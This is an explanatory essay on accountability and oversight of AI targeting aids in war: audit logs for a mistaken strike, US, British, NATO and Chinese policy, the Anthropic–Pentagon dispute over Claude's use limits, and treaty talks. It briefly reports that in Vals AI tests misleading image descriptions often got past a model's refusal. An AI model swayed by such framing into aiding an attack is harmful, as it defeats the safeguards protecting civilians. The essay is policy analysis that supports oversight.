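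If the model does not include rocket artillery, the team of lawyers, engineers and legislators should extend it. But they cannot meet while the vehicles are assembling, so the commander has to decide alone. The larger loops can help the next commander, provided that someone reports what happened and someone else is required to act on it.

Elands and colleagues say that their method gives "a clear attribution of responsibility and accountability". To test this claim, suppose the automatic defences fire at a drone above a family sheltering under a tarpaulin because the detector missed them. With good minutes from every loop, an investigator could find out who chose the rule, who accepted the detector and who switched it on. That is a real improvement on a system whose design choices nobody wrote down.

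But even with the minutes, it would be unclear who must answer for the family's deaths. Every member of the team has a mandate to decide, and the paper does not explain what happens if the lawyer objects and the others go ahead. It also sets no deadline for anyone to deal with a fault that operators report, so a warning could fail to reach the people who need it, as the Patriot test results did. Sharing responsibility more widely, as Elands and colleagues intend, is fairer to the commander, but it also means more people can blame one another.

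So the method allocates tasks more clearly than it allocates responsibility. A force could close much of this gap by naming one person for each decision who has the power to refuse it and a duty to explain it to someone outside the team. Naming that person in advance matters because after an accident everyone involved has a reason to understate their role. Boardman and McNeish describe an oversight framework, developed by Verdiesen and others, that includes recording who is responsible for the system's effects while it is in use.

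### What a useful record holds

Blanchard and Bruun warn that software used early in the targeting process can make it harder to work out how a decision to attack came about. They suggest that audit trails, which states have already discussed for autonomous weapons, could help with decision support too. For the strike on the rig, a useful record might contain the following:

| Item | Example entry | What it helps to establish |
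|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Original image, time, sensor and location error | Whether a person could have recognised the rig |
| Model version | Classifier 4.2, threshold 0.8 | Whether testers already knew of the fault |
| Rules applied | Wording and author of each rule; no-strike list of 3 March | Whether a rule or list was wrong or out of date |
| Uncertainty | Launcher 0.91, drilling equipment 0.07 | Whether the software had produced a competing label |
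| Alternatives shown | None | What the officer could have known |
| Time spent | Nine seconds; image not enlarged | Whether a proper check was possible |
| Changes and approvals | Display rule edited on 2 April; names of editor, approver and officer | Whom to question |

The fourth and fifth rows have to be separate because the display rule kept the second label off the screen. If the record contained only the scores, the officer would look careless for ignoring a label that was never displayed. The scores are still needed, because a record of the screen alone would hide the fact that the output of the force's own software had included a clue.

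The time recorded for a single approval may not show how carefully the officer examined the target. The officer may have studied the same site for an hour that morning, or may have left a picture open for two minutes while answering the telephone. Approval times are more useful across a whole shift. If one officer approved 200 targets at nine seconds each, investigators should ask the commander who set that pace to explain it.

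The force also has to keep old versions of the model and the rules so that investigators can rerun the case and change one thing at a time. For instance, they could restore the hidden label or replace the no-strike list with a current one. Some language models give different answers to the same request, so the record must also include the original answer.

A log of recommendations omits anything the software missed, such as a clinic the detector never marked. To find some of these misses, a force could save a random sample of images in which the software found nothing and have people examine them later. It could also log where each intelligence report came from, so that reviewers could spot a "second source" that only repeated the first.

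The US military would have known whether it used AI in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq if its records had included one more field, stating which software had nominated or assessed each target.

### Secrecy, retention and access

States usually keep Article 36 reviews secret for national security reasons. Buchan notes that this leads to uneven standards and doubts about whether states carry out rigorous reviews at all. For example, technologies sold through Brave1, Ukraine's online market for military units, reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review, but SIPRI finds few public details about how reviewers conduct it.

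A state can disclose how it conducts legal reviews without publishing the results. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a meeting in Geneva at which government experts voluntarily described their national practices. In April 2026 the ICRC brought lawyers, soldiers and engineers together in Kyiv to discuss how decision-support tools and decentralised development affect reviews, according to HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026). Such exchanges can spread good methods, but they do not let an outsider check whether a particular targeting aid passed its review.

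Secrecy is a stronger argument against publishing strike records than against keeping them. A log could reveal which features the detector uses, where the sensors are and who informed on whom. Storage costs are a weak reason not to keep records. If each of 5,000 daily recommendations came with 20 megabytes of images and data, a year's records would take up about 37 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard disks.

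Records of strikes, with the intelligence behind them, need to last for decades. War crimes before the ICC have no time limit, and the note that might have saved the school in Minab dated from 2019, seven years before the strike. Many rejected recommendations contain surveillance of people who had done nothing, so a force could delete most of these after a few years and keep a sample for measuring errors, unless an investigation or complaint had begun.

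The people who approved a bad strike should not be able to alter its record unnoticed. A system can guard against this by giving each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone outside the unit holds a copy of the later fingerprints, they can detect a change to an old entry because the recalculated fingerprints will no longer match. This method cannot show whether an entry was true when it was recorded or whether anything was left out.

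Access to the records could depend on the reader's task. Before approving the target, the officer needs to see the competing labels and the date of the no-strike list. Before the strike, the unit's legal adviser also needs the original image and the rule history. Testers need the errors from every headquarters, because one unit may see a fault only once. An investigator needs the complete record and should not report to the commander whose decisions are being examined. Courts and inspectors with security clearance need to be able to obtain that record without the commander's consent.

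The families of the rig's crew could receive a shorter account stating that software labelled the vehicle a launcher, that a second label never reached the officer, and that the officer approved the strike after nine seconds. This account would not reveal to an enemy how to fool the classifier.

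## What do national policies and international agreements require?

No treaty requires armed forces to log what their targeting software recommends, or to give an officer more than ten seconds to check each recommendation. Such duties have to come from a state's own policies. Governments have written many of these policies since 2021, along with several international declarations. These texts can be compared by whether they cover software that only gives advice, what they require of the people who use it, who checks compliance, and what happens when users don't comply.

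### Directive 3000.09

The best-known national rule is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. Its latest known public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions. It requires appropriate levels of human judgment, and senior Pentagon officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service.

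Whether the directive covers a targeting aid depends on how closely the aid is tied to a weapon. A weapon that points out possible targets but leaves the choice to an operator counts as semi-autonomous, so it must meet the general requirements but is exempt from the senior review. A program that nominates vehicles as targets on a headquarters computer is not obviously part of any weapon. The directive would therefore apply to the detector that mislabelled the drilling rig if it were built into a gunsight, but probably not if it ran on the officer's screen. Palantir representatives described a link between Maven's platform and an aircraft's fire-control computer, which falls somewhere between these two cases.

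The Pentagon itself enforces the directive. It can refuse to approve a weapon or discipline an officer who ignores the rules, but the families of the rig's crew could not bring a claim under the directive.

Even officials who favour faster adoption of AI think the directive is out of date. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that at a Senate hearing in May 2026, Joni Ernst, the subcommittee's Republican chair, said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that it "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from the war in Iran. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for a narrower fix, because officials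 and commentators use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" as if they meant the same thing.

### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump ordered an update on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the defence secretary) 90 days to issue it and requires a review every year. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks that a rapid update would pose to American troops and allies. He asked what would reduce those risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment.

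The deadline was 3 September. No new version is known to be public, but one may exist, because the Pentagon has recently made changes to related rules without announcing them.

The memorandum covers all AI that American national security agencies use, including targeting aids. It calls for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when necessary. Commanders remain accountable, but the passage on accountability concerns censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans, and does not mention verifying targets. Agencies must end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the policy, but the memorandum sets no penalty for commanders who do so and creates no right enforceable in court.

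The memorandum also rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in 2024, and its accompanying guidance. That guidance barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack unless they had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. Few American rules have dealt so directly with decision support. The guidance would have applied to the green line showing the officer that expected civilian harm was under the limit. The White House asked for a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, also within 90 days, and that policy could restore the testing and oversight requirements.

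### A targeting doctrine that few can read

The US military's joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces choose what to attack, is the American document that deals most directly with AI in targeting. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without telling the public. A new chapter on the future predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates each action to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

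The same document acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. It also adds material on reducing civilian harm. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the new chapter, which covers what may come later. The latest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders cannot see how thoroughly the current doctrine expects an officer to check a recommendation.

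Senior officers have been more cautious in public. According to AP, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, but that people must first be confident it will deliver violence only where they intend.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". That rules out blaming the software for the strike on the rig, but it does not settle how to divide the blame between the officer who approved the strike and the commander who set the pace.

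### The defence bill for 2027

Congress may turn some of this policy into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that sets defence policy. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June. It repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The draft gives these phrases some content:

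- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control.
- The system must give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.
- The Pentagon's operational test office must check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- A repository must collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

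The second requirement would preserve much of what an investigator of the rig strike would need, including the competing label that was never displayed. The repository could warn other headquarters about the same fault. The bill's definition of the systems it covers would determine whether either provision applies to software that only nominates targets. This is open to dispute because the provisions deal with autonomous weapons and military AI together.

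The test office might also struggle to do the work, because this year's Pentagon budget request would cut its funding by two thirds. In its draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, but forbids leaving a decision to launch a nuclear weapon to AI.

Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, contributed part of the text. According to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), his provision would write Directive 3000.09 into law and in effect override the President's order to change it. A future administration could then not weaken those requirements by issuing a new directive. But Kelly voted against the bill because of its cost and the war with Iran.

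None of this was law by late October. The House passed its own version, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to add robust guardrails to the bill. Both chambers must agree on one text before the President can sign it, and negotiators could drop the human-responsibility provisions.

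### Can a supplier's terms act as a check?

A company that sells AI to an armed force can write limits into the contract. Anthropic did this with its language model Claude, and the resulting dispute shows how much such limits can achieve.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon began asking Anthropic in autumn 2025 for a clause permitting "all lawful uses". By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for defence users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

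Maven reportedly ran Claude during the war with Iran. Neither restriction stopped Claude from helping to recommend a target to a person who then decided whether to approve it, so full compliance with Anthropic's terms would not have given the officer at the approval screen any extra protection against a false label.

Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It also thought that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the company's limits on Claude's use as advice from people who knew how their models failed. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

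The Pentagon replied that officials answerable to the public should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Hegseth said that no supplier would hold a veto. Michael, the under secretary, warned that Anthropic might alter or disable a model in the middle of an operation. He also said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits. If a missile were on its way, people could die because of the delay. Thayer (2026) makes a more general argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute. He writes that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

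On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. He then issued formal designations under two statutes, and each led to a separate court case.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand and misused a statute aimed at sabotage by an "adversary". She noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

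On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the opposite way under the second statute, by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the company's motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no quarrel" with the Californian ruling because the statutes differ. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk.

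Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the Washington case, which was still open in mid-November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Lin's temporary order from March had already gone to another appeals court (Anthropic, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

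In California, neither side disputed the facts that matter most for oversight. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and it cannot change or switch off a model after delivery. The defence version records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot access them. The company would learn of a breach only if somebody told it, and could then complain under the contract.

A restriction trained into the model stays in place wherever the model is used and needs no monitoring by the supplier. This is the kind of restriction that troubled the court in Washington. But it is a learned tendency, so staff cannot read or test it as they could a written rule. In the Vals AI tests, a misleading description of the images often overcame a model's refusal.

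American policy now leaves suppliers even less room to limit how the military uses their systems. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without government approval, disable or materially change a system the military relies on. Another supplier may also ask for no limits. Even without a veto, a supplier could usefully tell the buyer which objects its model confuses and how often.

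### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's main rule is *JSP 936*, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024. It applies to AI throughout the ministry, from office software to weapons, so it covers targeting aids. It builds on five principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the more serious ones to senior levels. Each major part of the ministry also has a senior officer for responsible AI.

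This suits decision support better than the American directive does, because nobody has to prove that a program is part of a weapon. But the ministry writes the rules, applies them and judges whether staff have followed them. No outside regulator can inspect a targeting aid or order the ministry to withdraw it, and a breach leads at most to internal consequences.

Those checks will soon have to cover more, because the government's 2025 defence review promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, linking sensors, decision-makers and weapons, with more than £1 billion of investment. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, an article for the charity Action on Armed Violence, raises concerns about human control, civilian casualties and the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. That failure would undermine *JSP 936* itself, because without good records of civilian deaths the ministry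 cannot find out whether its software is reducing harm or adding to it.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy sets out six principles of responsible use, which also cover AI in general: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. People must use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and must be able to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. The alliance set up a review board to help turn the principles into practical standards, but each member applies the principles nationally and faces no penalty for failing to meet them.

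NATO can test these principles on its own targeting platform, a version of Maven it bought in 2025 for its operational command. If the platform meets the principle of traceability, staff should be able to establish months later which model nominated a target and what the approving officer saw.

China's fullest statement is a position paper on military AI that it submitted to a conference of the weapons convention in December 2021. In it, China asks states to comply with international humanitarian law, reduce civilian casualties, keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control and ensure that people can suspend them at any time. Although the paper covers military AI broadly, China asks for human control only over weapons and proposes no inspections or penalties.

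In the talks on autonomous weapons, China has used a very narrow definition. In a 2018 paper, it limited the category to weapons that, among other things, carry out the whole task without human intervention and cannot be stopped once started. Few forces would want such a weapon, so a ban in those terms would barely restrict them, and it would not affect a program whose recommendations an officer approves.

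### Declarations without duties

Several international texts do cover decision support, but none of them binds the states that endorsed it.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Its commitments cover "military AI capabilities", a much wider term than weapons. Endorsing states should test these capabilities throughout their life, use methods that people can audit, and train staff to make informed judgements and resist automation bias. The training commitment is more relevant to an officer using AI decision support than most language about weapons, but each state decides whether its training is good enough.

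The REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) began the same month in The Hague, where about 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action. The second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that lists decision-support systems in combat among the uses needing special attention and affirms that responsibility can never pass to a machine. About 60 states endorsed it, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

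A United Nations resolution on AI in the military domain attracted wider support. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that the Assembly adopted it in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The subject is broad enough to include decision support, but the resolution's practical result was modest. It convened informal exchanges in Geneva where states could discuss a report by the Secretary-General, proposals for new norms and possible next steps.

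On the same day, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the command and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. Such systems inform decisions as well as transmit orders, so the text also covers decision support. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Russia and the United States, all nuclear powers with permanent seats on the Security Council, voted against it.

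In October 2026, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, announced an international forum on military AI. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026). All five permanent members of the Security Council have given money to UNIDIR's new AI centre, which may keep them talking. UNIDIR is also writing voluntary guidelines for companies, because it reasons that their design decisions help determine whether a system can operate lawfully. The guidelines could encourage suppliers to disclose known faults, but the Anthropic case suggests that a company will need more than a voluntary standard if its largest customer objects.

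### The talks on autonomous weapons

The only process that might produce binding rules is run by a UN expert group whose mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons systems. The elements that the group agreed in September 2026 affirm the need for human control and judgment. Its drafts describe lethal autonomous weapons systems as weapons and linked technology that can identify or select targets and attack them without human intervention in those tasks. An officer who approves a targeting aid's recommendation is intervening, so the aid falls outside this definition even if the officer knew little when approving it.

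The group must develop an instrument within two years, but the convention's review conference in November did not settle whether it will bind states. According to Anews, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and in a General Assembly committee the month before the conference, 163 states had supported negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". But the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block one. The conference also failed to review how states were carrying out the convention, because states disagreed about procedure.

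The table compares the instruments. "Internal" means that the force or ministry concerned decides for itself.

| Instrument | Covers decision support? | What people must do | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon system | Exercise appropriate judgment over force | Pentagon | Internal |
| US memorandum, June 2026 | Yes | Keep AI controllable; commanders stay accountable | Agencies | Suppliers can lose contracts |
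| Senate defence bill (draft) | Depends on its definitions | Supervise, intervene, stop the system | Pentagon test office | Entry in an incident repository |
| Anthropic's terms | Not if a person decides | Keep lethal decisions with a person | The customer itself | Contract claim, if Anthropic finds out |
| Britain's *JSP 936* | Yes | Assess risks; accept responsibility | Ministry | Internal |
| NATO principles | Yes | Use judgment and care | Each member | No set penalty |
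| China's 2021 paper | Mainly weapons | Keep control; be able to suspend | Nobody named | No set penalty |
| Political Declaration | Yes | Take care; train against automation bias | Each state | No set penalty |
| REAIM blueprint | Yes, by name | Remain responsible | Each state | No set penalty |
| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Yes | Exchange views | Nobody named | No set penalty |
| Weapons-convention elements | Not if a person approves | Exercise control and judgment | Undecided | Undecided |

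The texts that cover the decision support officers use are mostly principles or internal policy, while the proposals most likely to become law focus on weapons that fire by themselves. No instrument in the table lets anyone outside the government inspect a targeting aid and order a force to stop using it.

### Would binding rules help?

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Recent US policy strengthens the case for a treaty, which is harder to change than a directive. A single memorandum cancelled the 2024 condition on casualty estimates and ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 within three months. A treaty could also reassure a careful force that its rivals had accepted similar limits, which matters if the main reason for removing people from decisions is that the enemy might do so first.

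The United States has long argued in the UN talks that existing humanitarian law is enough. Distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to any attack, whatever equipment is used, and bind the people who carry it out. On this view, states need to explain and apply these duties, and policy and shared good practice are enough to do so. American delegates have added that more precise weapons could spare civilians, so a badly drafted ban might do harm. Technology also changes quickly. Michael expects the Pentagon to revise its own rules more often than before, and nearly two hundred parties could not revise a treaty that often.

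The American argument is persuasive about what the law requires. An attacker who doesn't verify a target already violates the law, so a new treaty repeating that duty would add little. The argument is weaker on proof and procedure. Humanitarian law requires "feasible" precautions, but it does not require a log of what the officer saw, a test of how often staff catch false labels, or an inspector who can read the results. Without these, victims may be unable to show that a force broke the law, even if that force accepts every legal duty.

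A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not fill this gap, and it could encourage armed forces to avoid its restrictions by keeping a person at the screen to click "approve" every few seconds. Negotiators could prevent this by defining human intervention by what the person is able to do. For example, an approval might count only if the officer could see the original image and the competing labels, had time to examine them, and could refuse without asking anyone.

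States that reject a treaty could adopt the same test in their own rules. The Senate committee's requirement to record the data and logic behind target selection needs no international agreement. If Congress expressly extended that requirement to software that only recommends targets, an investigator could find the rig's second label even if the Geneva talks never produced a binding text.
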